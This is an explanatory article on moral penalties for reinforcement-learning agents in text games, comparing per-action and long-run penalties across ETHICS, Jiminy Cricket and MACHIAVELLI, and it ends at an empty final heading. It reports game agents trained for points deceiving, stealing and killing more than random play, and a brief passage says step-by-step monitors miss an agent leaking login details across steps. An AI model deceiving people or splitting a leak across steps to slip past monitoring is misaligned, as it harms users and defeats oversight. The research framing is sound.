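# Myopic and Non-Myopic Moral Penalties: Scoring an Action by Itself or by What It Leads To

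## How an agent that learns by reward is given a moral score

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward normally measures success at a task, such as winning a game or reaching a destination, and does not change if the agent lies or steals along the way. One remedy is to give each action a moral score that measures how wrong it is in the given situation, with zero for an action that is not wrong. A penalty based on this score then steers the agent away from wrongdoing. The designer still has to decide whether the penalty should depend only on the action itself or also on what it leads to. For example, a driver who breaks a traffic rule to avoid a crash has done something wrong if the action is judged by itself, but has probably done the best thing available if its consequences count too.

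### Rewards, returns and Q-values

The standard picture, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, is a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state. The rule by which the agent picks its action is its policy, which may name one action for each state or give each available action a probability. Researchers usually assume that the agent can observe the state in full, and that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A problem of this kind is a Markov decision process. (In the text games described below the assumption holds only roughly, since the player reads a description of one room and cannot see the rest of the game world.)

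The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the total of its rewards over time, and most methods count later rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 usually written γ, once for each step of delay. Suppose an adventurer can either sell a lamp for 5 points, after which nothing more happens, or light it for 2 points, gain nothing at the next step and find a treasure worth 10 points at the step after. With γ = 0.9, the return from lighting the lamp is 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1, which is more than the 5 from selling it. With γ = 0.5, the return from lighting it drops to 4.5, so selling is better. With γ = 0, only the immediate rewards of 2 and 5 count, and textbooks call an agent with this setting myopic.

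A return belongs to one particular run. Before acting, the agent can only have an expectation of it, and *value* is the name for that expectation, a distinction that *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) takes some care over. If the treasure turns out to be missing half the time, then lighting the lamp brings a return of 10.1 in some runs and 2 in others, and its value (at γ = 0.9) is 6.05. The value of taking a given action in a given state, and then carrying on under the policy, is the Q-value of that action:

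Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the state, a is the action taken there, r₀ is the reward for that action, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at the next two steps, and E is the average over everything that might happen. Many agents learn estimates of these Q-values from experience and then favour the action with the highest one. The agent need not search through possible futures before each move, because each action's estimate already includes the rewards expected later. A moral penalty does not include later consequences unless someone designs it to.

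### Where moral scores come from

The most direct source of a moral score is human judgement. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 short scenarios with separate parts for justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. For the commonsense part, the researchers asked crowdworkers to write one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Other workers relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers discarded any scenario with low agreement. They also took longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, keeping only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

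This filtering makes the labels reliable, but it leaves out cases that matter here, in which an act that is usually wrong is justified this once by what it prevents. ETHICS treats "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might break in to save someone, because the dataset is meant to hold clear cases under ordinary assumptions. The ETHICS annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and annotators in India matched their commonsense verdicts 93.9% of the time. *JETHICS* (2025) supplies a Japanese counterpart with the same categories. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes a larger collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which merges the commonsense part of ETHICS with three others and also reflects the population that supplied its judgements.

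No collection of labeled actions covers everything an agent might do, so researchers train classifiers on the labels to predict the label for a new description. Of the language models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2020, RoBERTa-large did best on the ordinary commonsense test, with 90.4% correct. On a harder set, filtered to remove superficial clues, it got 63.4% correct, where guessing would give 50%. These results are old for language models, but they matter here because the same kind of model supplied the moral scores in the first experiments with moral penalties in text games.

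A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels also produces a score that reflects its confidence that an act is wrong more than how serious the wrong is. It may assign a higher probability of wrongness to stealing a purse than to some obscure act of sabotage that does more harm. ETHICS also contains a task meant to produce a graded scale, in which a model learns from ranked pairs how pleasant a situation is for the person in it, but the resulting scale was erratic. RoBERTa-large gave a half-full cup 0.2 and a half-empty one −1.7, and it rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident. Such errors may do little harm if the designer only wants to know whether an act is wrong, but they do much more if the designer adds up the scores of several acts and compares the totals.

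The remaining source is a formal rule: any action that meets a stated condition receives a stated penalty. Rules draw sharp boundaries, and anyone can check whether an agent has crossed one. But as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, rules conflict and have exceptions, and engineers who write safety constraints for machines sometimes find that no behaviour satisfies all of them. A rule about money found in the street, for example, would have to distinguish picking up a penny, which is usually fine, from taking cash out of a lost wallet, which is not, and then make further distinctions for other cases.

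### The Jiminy Cricket environments

Most of the experiments on moral penalties discussed here use a set of 25 text adventure games by Infocom, a leading publisher of such games in the 1980s. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) added moral labels to the games' source code. In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a scene and types a command, such as "go west"; the game prints the result and occasionally awards points for a solved puzzle. Together the games contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. A group of computer science students learned the programming language Infocom had used, spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of code, and added 3,712 annotations. Each label records a human judgement, and the program reports it exactly when a player's action triggers the annotated line. Because the labels are attached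 to the code rather than to recordings of play, they can cover wrongs that no player has yet thought of committing.

Each label has a valence (negative or positive), an affected party (the agent itself or others), and a severity from 1 to 3. Killing or torturing a person is negative, affects others and has severity 3. Theft, injury and killing an animal have severity 2, while lying, trespassing and eavesdropping have severity 1. A failed attempt is rated one level below the completed act, with a minimum of 1. For example, in *Ballyhoo*, a game set in a circus, an agent that types "get glasses" in front of a blind guard fails to steal his dark glasses. The attempt is labelled severity 1, and the game's own score doesn't change. To check the scheme, two annotators independently labelled 42 scenarios. They agreed every time on valence and on who was affected, and 95% of the time on severity.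 The sample is small, and the agreement shows that people can apply the scheme consistently, not that the scheme is right.

The labels are *pro tanto*, a term from the moral philosophy of W. D. Ross. A *pro tanto* wrong has a bad aspect that other considerations may outweigh. In *The Lurking Horror*, a player who smashes a window with a weapon receives a negative label of severity 2 for damage to property. The label is the same whether the player was bored or trying to escape a monster, so it doesn't show whether the player should have broken the window. Hendrycks and colleagues say that smashing windows might sometimes be necessary, and that if breaking the window averts a disaster, the total for the whole game will reflect the benefit. This is true only if the disaster has negative labels of its own, because otherwise avoiding it doesn't change the total.

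Immorality, one of the paper's three measures for scoring agents, is the sum of the severities of all negative labels affecting others in one episode (one play of a game up to a fixed limit of steps). Positive labels do not offset it, so an agent that breaks a window to save a life still scores 2. Adding severities also treats a ranking as a quantity, so three lies weigh as much as one killing. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that one could choose other weights, such as counting murder a hundred times as heavily as theft.

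Percent Completion measures progress at the task. Agents of that period tended to get stuck near the beginning of a game, so the researchers also started them 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the way along a walkthrough, a solution written by a human expert. If the score at the starting point is s₀, the maximum is s_max and the agent finishes with s, then

Percent Completion = 100 × (s − s₀) / (s_max − s₀).

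An agent that starts with 10 points out of a possible 110 and ends with 15 has gained 5 of the 100 remaining points, so its Percent Completion is 5%. Relative Immorality is Immorality divided by Percent Completion, which gives the immorality per percentage point of progress. The averages over all 25 games show why this ratio is needed. The CALM agent, in the second row, uses a language model to propose commands and Q-values to choose among them, with no moral penalty.

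| Player | Immorality | Percent Completion | Relative Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among proposed commands | 2.75 | 0.88 | 3.12 |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
| Human expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100 | 0.14 |

The expert is by far the worst of the three by the first measure because the expert finishes the game and the others barely start it. The ratio corrects for this, but it compares agents on the few points they earn, and wrongs committed late in a game may differ from those committed at the start.

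In the walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are labelled immoral. One game awards points for killing a lizard in a gruesome way, and another gives none for helping an old man. The experts took few unnecessary immoral actions, so carelessness explains little of this. An agent trained on points alone will therefore regularly learn to do things that are labelled immoral. The figure does not show that 17.2% of these actions were wrong all things considered, because the labels are *pro tanto* and some of the actions may have been justified. The conflict between points and morality also varies greatly between games. The expert route through *Deadline*, a detective story, incurs no Immorality, while the route through *Zork II* averages 37.6.

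### Myopic and non-myopic penalties

Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) introduced the contrast between myopic and non-myopic policies into this line of work in *Ethics in Action*. They were replying to the "artificial conscience" of 2021, which lowers the Q-value of any action judged immoral by a fixed amount. They called the resulting policy myopic, or short-sighted, because the penalty depends only on the present action and ignores how that action affects the morality of what the agent does later. A non-myopic policy also counts an estimate of the wrongs that later actions will involve. They claim to be first only within text-based adventure games. The technique came from research on safe reinforcement learning, where engineers were already limiting an agent's expected total cost over time.

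A myopic, or per-action, penalty depends only on c(s, a), the moral cost of taking action a in state s. A non-myopic penalty is based on the action's long-run moral cost, which is c(s, a) plus the expected moral costs of what follows from it. This long-run cost has the same form as a Q-value, with moral costs in place of rewards.

"Myopic" here describes the penalty, and the agent need not be myopic in the textbook sense of having a discount factor of zero. The agent with the artificial conscience still chooses actions by their Q-values, which include rewards many steps away. If a burglary several moves ahead will earn points, those points raise the Q-value of walking towards the house now, but the penalty for the burglary applies only once the agent is at the door and considering whether to break in.

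## Penalising each action on its own

The artificial conscience that Hendrycks and colleagues built in 2021 lets an agent learn a game in the ordinary way and steps in only when the agent picks its next command. Researchers call this policy shaping, because it changes which action the agent selects and leaves the game's rewards alone. (The main alternative, reward shaping, subtracts the penalty from the reward that the agent learns from.)

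### How the artificial conscience works

A player in a text adventure can type anything, so the agent first needs a short list of sensible commands. This list comes from CALM, a language model introduced in *Keep CALM and Explore* (2020) and trained on 426 transcripts of people playing text games. Hendrycks and colleagues retrained the model without the 25 Infocom games.

The moral check first turns each proposed command into a short sentence, such as "I take lantern." The RoBERTa-large classifier, trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS, then scores how immoral the action is from that sentence alone. Because the classifier gets no description of the room, it gives "I take lantern" the same score whether the lantern belongs to the player or to somebody else. The moral cost here therefore depends only on the action, whereas the c(s, a) defined above also depends on the state.

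The program then compares the score with a threshold of 0.39. The researchers had CALM propose 100 commands at each step of the expert walkthroughs, and set the threshold so that the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the commands that were not immoral. The classifier was mediocre at telling immoral commands from the others. Given a random command of each kind, it scored the immoral one higher 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

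If the score is above the threshold, the program subtracts a fixed penalty from the Q-value:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here f(a) is the classifier's score, τ is the threshold, and the expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty is β, which Hendrycks and colleagues set to 10 in all their experiments. (They write γ for it, the letter used above for the discount factor.)

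A penalty of 10 amounts to a ban because the CALM agent chooses commands by softmax. It picks at random, with each command's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its Q-value. Subtracting 10 from a command's Q-value divides its odds relative to any other command by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Suppose the agent can either steal a purse, with a Q-value of 5, or walk on, with a Q-value of 3. Without the penalty, it steals 88% of the time. The penalty lowers the Q-value of stealing to −5, and the agent then steals about once in 3,000 tries.

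The ban can fail in two ways. First, it depends on the scale of the game's rewards. A flagged command would still be the most likely choice if its Q-value beat every alternative by more than 10. Second, the ban has no effect when the classifier flags every command on the list, because all the values fall by 10 and the differences between them stay the same. The agent then chooses exactly as it would have without the penalty. Given only a lie and a killing to choose from, it would favour the killing if that earned more points.

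Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a version without the threshold, which subtracts 10 times the raw score, but it did worse on every measure. The classifier gives many innocent actions a score somewhat above zero, and multiplying by 10 makes these small errors matter. If it scores "open door" at 0.05 and "open case" at 0.20, the two commands lose 0.5 and 2 points, and the odds shift by a factor of about 4.5 towards the door for no moral reason. With a threshold, neither command loses anything, while a wrong that scores 0.6 loses the full 10 points instead of 6. But the threshold discards any information the score carries about how wrong an action is.

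### Results in the 25 games

The researchers trained each version of the agent on all 25 games from five starting points, for 125 runs per version. Training lasted 15,000 steps, with up to 100 commands per episode. The averages below come from the last 50 episodes of training.

| Agent | Immorality | Percent Completion | Relative Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, no conscience | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
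| Conscience with raw scores | 2.42 | 3.08 | 0.79 |
| Conscience with threshold | 1.90 | 3.64 | 0.52 |
| Conscience with perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52 | 0.04 |

The artificial conscience lowered average Immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text reports a 64% fall and lower Immorality in 23 of the 25 games, but its tables give 39% and 22 games. Immorality rose slightly in *Cutthroats*, *Seastalker* and *Zork II*.

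Two games also account for just over half of the total fall in Immorality, which dropped from 10.76 to 1.47 in *Starcross* and from 9.31 to 2.70 in *Moonmist*. In the other 23 games, the average fell by about a quarter. The *Starcross* agent made no progress with or without the conscience, so its many wrongs had not helped it progress. The conscience's effect on progress also varied by game. It cut completion in *Sherlock* from 4.40% to 2.30% and doubled it in *Enchanter*, from 1.79% to 3.57%. Some of this variation is probably luck, because there was only one run for each game and starting point.

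In the last row of the table, the agent uses the games' built-in human labels instead of the classifier. This removes 93% of the Immorality that remained under the classifier, so most of what the conscience missed was due to bad labelling, not the form of the penalty. The result supports per-action penalties, at least for agents that get less than 4% of the way through a game. Such agents have few chances to discover that an early choice leads to trouble much later.

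Hendrycks and colleagues explain the remaining 0.13 as wrongs that the underlying CALM agent "cannot avoid". This is plausible, since a penalty of 10 should almost always steer the agent to an unpenalised command if one is on the list. But the agent can only choose from the commands CALM proposes, and these may leave out an unpenalised command that the game allows. About three-fifths of the remainder comes from *Witness*, *Border Zone* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In *Witness*, perfect labels only reduced Immorality from 1.85 to 1.06. The paper does not examine whether the agent could have avoided these situations by acting differently a few steps earlier.

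Every flagged action loses the same 10 points, however severe it is. One variant suggests that ignoring severity matters. The researchers replaced the classifier with the ETHICS model that rates how pleasant a situation is, and flagged any action rated below a cut-off. Overall Immorality was 2.44, clearly worse than the classifier's 1.90, but Immorality from the gravest wrongs alone (killing, torture and the like) was lower, at 0.040 per episode against 0.054. These last two numbers are tiny and the difference could easily be noise, but the agent with the lower total does not always commit fewer grave wrongs.

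### Whether the penalty reaches earlier choices

So far the penalty has affected only the choice of the next command. Whether the artificial conscience is really myopic depends on whether the penalty also affects what the agent learns.

An agent of this kind learns by correcting its estimates. After it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves Q(s, a) a little towards a target:

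target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The second term is the value of the best action in the new state, discounted by one step. A designer who has added a conscience can compute this target from the original Q-values or from the penalised ones, Q′.

Suppose an agent in the street can walk to a park, where it will find a coin worth 2 points, or to a house, where it can commit a burglary worth 5 points or leave with nothing. The discount factor is 0.9 and the penalty for burglary is 10. With unshaped targets, walking to the house is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and walking to the park is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the agent usually goes to the house. Once it is there, the penalty lowers the value of burglary to −5, so the agent nearly always leaves with nothing, having missed the coin. With shaped targets, the best option at the house is leaving, worth 0, so the agent prefers the park.

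The difference is greater if the door locks behind the agent and the only options inside are the burglary and an assault worth 3 points. With unshaped targets, the walk to the house is still worth 4.5. With shaped targets, the best option inside is worth −5, which lowers the value of the walk to −4.5, so the agent stays away even though the walk is innocent in itself.

Shaped targets would in fact turn the method into something else. If the penalised values appear in the target, then once learning has settled (and leaving aside the average over chance) they satisfy

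Q′(s, a) = r − β · 1[f(a) > τ] + γ · max Q′(s′, a′)

This is the equation for reward shaping, in which the agent loses β points of reward every time it takes a flagged action.

The paper does not state whether Hendrycks and colleagues used shaped or unshaped targets, but its wording suggests unshaped ones. It describes the method as standard Q-learning combined with moral knowledge to obtain a shaped policy, and it treats reward shaping as a separate technique. It credits reward shaping with the advantage of "seeing the consequences of actions", which would be odd to single out if policy shaping had the same advantage. *Towards Capable and Ethical Text-based Game Agents* (Shi, 2025) writes the target with the original Q-values for a later agent with the same kind of penalty, but that is evidence only about Shi's agent. A definite answer would have to come from the experiment scripts in the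 published code, *jiminy cricket* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021). Li and colleagues' description of the method as myopic is correct only if the targets were unshaped.

Even with unshaped targets, the ban has some indirect effect on learning. An agent that almost never commits burglary has little chance to learn that burglary earns points, so it may learn only a weak preference for going to the house. This protection depends on having the conscience from the start of training. An agent that gets its conscience after training on points alone has already learned which wrongs earn points and how to reach them.

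### MACHIAVELLI and policy shaping after training

In 2023, Pan and colleagues applied the artificial conscience to MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player chooses from a list of options, so the agent needs no language model to propose commands. Labels on the scenes record thirteen kinds of ethical violation, including deception, stealing and killing, as well as gains in power and harm to other characters' well-being. The conscience subtracts penalties as before, but with separate scores for immorality, power and loss of well-being. Its classifier now takes the scene as input along with the action, so it can use context to judge whether a lantern belongs to somebody else.

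Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, moved the moral correction to the time after training. They first trained an agent for each game on points alone. Separately, they trained a classifier for each kind of violation on other games. When the agent plays, the program mixes two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_RL(a) + α · P_attribute(a)

P_RL is the softmax of the agent's Q-values, as before. P_attribute comes from the classifier and is higher for options that seem less likely to involve the violation. The weight α ranges from 0, where only points count, to 1, where only the classifier counts. Changing α or targeting another violation doesn't require retraining the agent.

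Mixing restrains the agent less than subtraction does. If the trained agent would kill a guard with probability 0.9 and the classifier gives that option 0.02, then at α = 0.5 the agent still kills the guard 46% of the time. Mixing also interferes needlessly in scenes with no morally relevant option. The classifier gives all the options similar scores, so its share of the decision is close to a random pick. A thresholded penalty would not affect the agent's choice there. The raw-score version of the 2021 conscience had a similar fault.

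Mujtaba and colleagues tested on ten of the benchmark's 30 test games, chosen to cover the different violations. They report violations as a percentage of those committed by an agent that picks options at random, and points as a percentage of the maximum.

| Agent | Points | Deception | Killing | Stealing | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 142 | 162 | 134 | 162 |
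| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 98 | 102 | 105 | 106 |
| Shaped after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 79 | 101 | 93 | 100 |
| Shaped after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 65 | 50 | 71 | 95 |
| Perfect labels | 13.1 | 34 | 30 | 43 | 82 |

Each of the last three rows represents a group of agents, each of which tries to avoid a single kind of violation. The figure under "Deception" is for the agent that tries to avoid deception, and the figure under "Killing" is for the agent that tries to avoid killing. "All violations" is the average, across these agents, of all the violations each one committed, including the kinds it was not trying to avoid. The 82 in the bottom row is therefore not the level that would remain if an agent with perfect labels tried to avoid every violation at once.

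Training on points alone made the agents considerably worse than random choice, and both kinds of shaping undid most of this. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method does better than the conscience built in during training. It does reduce violations more, by a small margin in total and a larger one for deception, but it also loses far more points. At α = 0.5 the agent loses nearly half its points, and at α = 1 it scores no better than random. At α = 0.2 the mixed agent's total violations come to 106, the same as for the agent trained with a conscience, but it earns 19.2% of the points, compared with 27.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer method, whose agents were not aiming to reduce the total. Even so, the older method seems to offer the better trade-off when it is practical to train an agent for each game.

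Results varied widely between games, and the reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing relative to the agent trained on points were not statistically significant. Some of the loss in points was due to the classifiers, which caught about 90% of violations on average. Violations are rare, however, and false alarms were common. The figures for the killing classifier imply that only about one in nine of the options it flagged involved killing.

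The results for the agents with perfect labels reveal more about the limits of judging each option by itself. These agents ignore points, and each has only one kind of violation to avoid, yet they still commit it at 16% (non-physical harm) to 44% (spying) of the random agent's rate. Mujtaba and colleagues note that in some scenes every available option involves a violation. Many other scenes offer no choice at all. If these agents always took an option without the label when there was one, every remaining violation happened in a scene with no such option. The paper calls their performance an upper bound, which holds for agents that pick the best option in each scene as it comes. An agent that also avoided scenes with only violating options could do better.

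Agents steered away from killing tended to deceive and spy more, and Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the games often present deception as the milder alternative to violence. A designer who mainly wants less killing may accept that trade-off, but cannot express that preference by penalising both equally.

### The practical case for immediate penalties

Per-action penalties are easy to add and require no forecast. The artificial conscience adds one subtraction to an existing agent, with two numbers to set, and the researchers did not have to change the learning algorithm or the games. The classifier only has to recognise that "I steal the purse" describes a theft, which is much easier than predicting what the theft will lead to forty moves later, and an error about one action does not affect the scores of the actions that lead up to it.

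Penalising each action on its own is also easy to audit. For every command the agent passed over, a log can show the sentence the classifier read, the score it gave and the threshold the score exceeded. If the agent refuses to open a harmless case, an inspector can trace the refusal to a single bad score. Mujtaba and colleagues built a viewer that shows a whole playthrough as a chain of choices, with violations in red and the labels for each option. A long-run estimate is harder to check because it combines many possible futures into one number.

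The classifier is trained beforehand, so the penalty works from the agent's first step of training. Hendrycks and colleagues found that agents with the conscience acted immorally less often at every stage, including the earliest. An agent that has to learn from experience how wrong its actions are must commit wrongs, or see them committed, before it can avoid them. This would matter a great deal for a robot learning in someone's home, though it hardly matters in a game.

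The method is also easy to modify, though the results can be unexpected. Sagar's *Patronus* keeps the subtraction and the strength of 10 but replaces the single verdict with five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each has a weight, so a user can make betrayal count for more than disobedience, and a virtue adds as many points as a vice subtracts. With equal weights of 0.2, an action that offends against only one of the five loses 2 points. This divides its odds by about 7, a mild discouragement, whereas the original penalty divided them by 22,000, effectively a ban. Corrections applied after training carry a different risk, because whoever controls the weights can reverse their effect. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents with a trained-in conscience towards deception, at α = 0.8, the agents' deception score rose from 98 to 162.

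One of Shi's two objections to fixed penalties is that the right size is hard to choose when a game rarely awards points, because the Q-values then give little guidance on what counts as large. Shi's agent, MorAL, does not subtract a penalty. It gives a 14% weight in its decisions to a language model that has learned from the agent's more successful and less immoral playthroughs. On 15 of the Infocom games, MorAL had an average Immorality of 2.11, against 2.23 for the artificial conscience, and a completion of 5.83%, against 4.90%. This is weak evidence that the newer design is better, because MorAL trained for 50,000 steps, while the conscience's figures match those from 2021, when the agents trained for 15,000.

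Shi's second objection is that some wrongs are necessary for progress. In *Zork I*, the player has to take someone else's lantern to get any further. The 2021 results are at least consistent with this. With the classifier, which receives only a harmless-sounding sentence about a lantern, completion in *Zork I* was 6.49%, compared with 5.32% for the agent without a conscience. With perfect labels, it dropped to 2.57%.

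## How one choice can close off moral options

In the example of the house whose door locks behind the agent, a penalty on each action by itself comes too late to prevent a crime. A fuller example with three courses of action shows when such a penalty goes wrong and by how much.

### The courier robot

Suppose a courier robot is carrying medicine to a patient. It can take the fast road (course A), cross a private yard without permission (B), or wait for the owner's permission and then cross (C). Driving down the road is blameless in itself, but it leads to a crossing where the robot cannot stop in time, and every option it has there is a grave wrong with a moral penalty of 3. Trespassing has a moral penalty of 1 and leads to nothing worse. Waiting has no moral penalty now or later. The robot earns more task reward the sooner the medicine arrives. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that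 all this is certain and that later penalties are not discounted.

| Course | Moral cost now | Moral cost later | Task return | Score after a penalty of 10 per unit of present moral cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast road | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| B: cross without permission | 1 | 0 | 9 | −1 |
| C: wait for permission | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The robot takes A, the course with the most wrongdoing. It ranks B last, although B involves only a third as much wrongdoing as A.

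A harsher penalty would not help. The fast road incurs no penalty at the moment of choice, so a penalty of 1,000 would lower B's score to −991 and leave A's at 10. The penalty applies at the crossing, but it lowers every option there by the same 30 points, so the robot acts as it would have without it. With the shaped targets described above, the loss at the crossing would lower the value of the fast road to −20, and the robot would wait for permission.

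A robot with no penalty would also take A for its return of 10, so the penalty did not cause the bad choice. If the road were closed, the penalty would work as intended, moving the robot from B to C. Li and colleagues illustrate the same danger with a diagram in which an innocent first step leads to worse wrongs than a mildly immoral one.

### When immediate scores give the wrong order

Write c(a) for the moral cost of action a now and L(a) for the expected later cost, so that the long-run moral cost is c(a) + L(a). A per-action penalty treats a as less wrong than b whenever

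c(a) < c(b).

But a is the worse of the two in the long run whenever

c(a) + L(a) > c(b) + L(b).

Subtracting c(a) and L(b) from both sides of the second line gives

L(a) − L(b) > c(b) − c(a).

The per-action penalty puts the two actions in the wrong order exactly when the first and last of these inequalities both hold. Action a then looks better now, but it adds more wrongdoing later than it avoids now. For the courier, taking the fast road instead of trespassing avoids 1 unit of wrongdoing now and adds 3 units later.

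The later penalty is an expected value, so the ranking can depend on how likely the trouble is. If the crossing is dangerous with probability p and harmless otherwise, then L(A) = 3p, and the road is worse than trespassing when p is above one third. At p = 0.2, the road's expected later penalty is 0.6, so the per-action penalty correctly ranks it as the lesser wrong, even though one run in five ends in disaster.

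The fast road and waiting need separate treatment because neither incurs an immediate penalty. The per-action penalty ranks them equally, so the choice between them depends on the task return. Such ties are common when a threshold reduces every score to yes or no.

Immediate scores are enough when the choice does not affect later moral penalties, because L(a) − L(b) is then zero. Researchers call the extreme case a contextual bandit, a problem in which, as Murphy explains, the agent's action does not influence the situation it meets next. In online advertising, one of Murphy's examples, the advertisement a website shows to one visitor normally does not affect who visits next, so a designer who wants to prevent misleading advertisements can score each one by itself. This no longer works if the same visitor keeps coming back and believes the advertisements a little more each time.

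The immediate score ranks two actions correctly if the one that is worse now is also at least as bad later, as when one lie requires further lies to cover it. Immediate scores also suffice if the agent always has an option with no moral penalty and always takes it, because every later penalty is then zero, whatever the agent does first. This is probably why perfect labels worked so well in the Infocom games.

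For cases in between, a designer can try to build the later penalty into the immediate score. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) describes an algorithm that chooses as if its actions had no delayed effects, but whose reward includes a term that mimics those effects. Similarly, a designer could give the fast road a moral penalty of 3 from the start. Arguably, this was the right figure all along, since a driver who knowingly takes a road that ends in a collision is reckless. But someone still has to forecast where the road leads before labelling it. And if the agent also adds up later penalties, it will count the same wrong twice, once on the road and again at the crossing.

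### Four kinds of failure

Per-action penalties can fail in four ways. Two come from ignoring the future, and a better immediate score can largely fix the other two.

The courier's fast road is an example of a blameless step that leads to a forced violation, a wrong that an agent commits when it has no acceptable option left. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, finds the same problem with normative supervisors, programs that work out which actions are legal in the current state and let a learning agent choose only among those. The agent may pick a legal action that makes a later violation unavoidable. For example, a taxi might legally turn into a narrow one-way street and find the far end blocked by a fallen tree, so that it has to reverse against the traffic or drive on the pavement.

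A prohibition dilemma is a situation in which every feasible action is forbidden, and philosophers disagree about whether such dilemmas exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* distinguishes dilemmas that people bring on themselves by earlier wrongdoing, such as making two promises they know to conflict, from dilemmas that the world imposes on them. The courier fits neither description well, because its own choice led it to the crossing, but that choice was not wrong according to its scores. Some philosophers hold that a moral theory should tell people what to do in their present circumstances, however those circumstances arose. That is a reasonable standard for a robot already at the crossing, which should still do the least harm it can. But the designer sets the robot's policy before it leaves, and can keep it off the road.

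A ban on a small wrong can also block the least harmful course. The encyclopedia describes an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic to save his life. A strict ban on causing pain would forbid the operation, and the soldier would die, because the ban applies to the pain of the operation but not to the death that follows from walking away.

A small change to the courier example produces this failure. Suppose the owner of the yard is away, so the robot can't wait for permission, and traffic lowers the return from the fast road to 8. Without a penalty, the robot would cross the yard for a return of 9, at a moral cost of 1. Any penalty greater than 1 per unit of moral cost makes it take the road instead, at a moral cost of 3. The penalty therefore causes two extra units of wrongdoing, whereas in the original example it only failed to prevent wrongdoing.

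Alcaraz accepts that committing a violation now is sometimes better than a worse one that would otherwise become unavoidable. Li and colleagues argue that a slightly immoral action can reduce an agent's total immorality. They allow that a high fixed penalty suits a designer who wants no immoral behaviour at all. Even for that designer, the penalty only works while the agent still has an option that isn't immoral.

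Thresholds cause a different problem, because many wrongs can each fall below the threshold and still add up. Suppose the penalty applies only to actions with a moral cost above 0.4, and driving over the corner of somebody's lawn has a moral cost of 0.1. If the robot does this on each of 40 deliveries, it causes 4 units of moral cost, more than it would cause at the crossing, without being penalized. Looking ahead doesn't help if the program first sets every moral cost below the threshold to zero, because the long-run total is then also zero. The designer has to add up the original costs, but this brings back the small scoring errors that the threshold was meant to remove, so 40 harmless actions wrongly scored at 0.1 each would also total 4.

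Studies of AI agents that use software tools describe a related problem. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing login details and then sends an email. Each step seems safe in isolation, but together they leak the details. The paper argues that a monitor checking each step independently cannot detect the leak. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting danger while an agent is still working, similarly criticizes step-by-step checks, and adds that checks on a whole sequence usually happen only after it has ended.

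In the leak example, reading the document may be entirely innocent, and sending the email is wrong because of what the agent has read, so this is not quite a case of small wrongs adding up. A monitor with a record of the document could score the email itself as a leak and stop it in time. The agent could still avoid doing wrong by not sending the email. To catch this leak, the monitor needs a fuller record of the past but no forecast.

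As in the earlier choice between a lie and a killing, a penalty that lowers every option equally doesn't change which one the robot chooses. Suppose that at a different crossing the robot can swerve, with a moral cost of 2 and a return of 8, or drive straight on, with a moral cost of 3 and a return of 10. With a flat penalty of 10 for any wrong, swerving scores −2 and driving on scores 0, so the robot commits the graver wrong. With a penalty of 10 per unit of moral cost, the scores are −12 and −20, so the robot swerves. The designer can therefore correct this failure by scaling the penalty to severity, without predicting anything.

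*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes another remedy, a supervisor that normally removes every action that breaks a rule. When no permitted action is left, a "lesser evil" component scores the remaining actions by how much of the rule system they violate, and the supervisor recommends only those that violate it least. This restores some guidance, but choosing the lesser evil now may lead to greater ones later. Alcaraz points out that an agent under this kind of supervision has learned to predict rewards and not future violations, so it has no good basis for choosing among illegal actions.

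If all the options are equally wrong even after considering what follows, the penalty should not affect the choice. When a rescuer can save only one of two drowning people, few would say that she does wrong whichever one she saves. Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist conclude that her duty is to save one or the other. Similarly, the penalties give a robot facing two equally grave wrongs no reason not to choose whichever better serves its task, though doing so may seem cold.

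### Lost options and likelier wrongs

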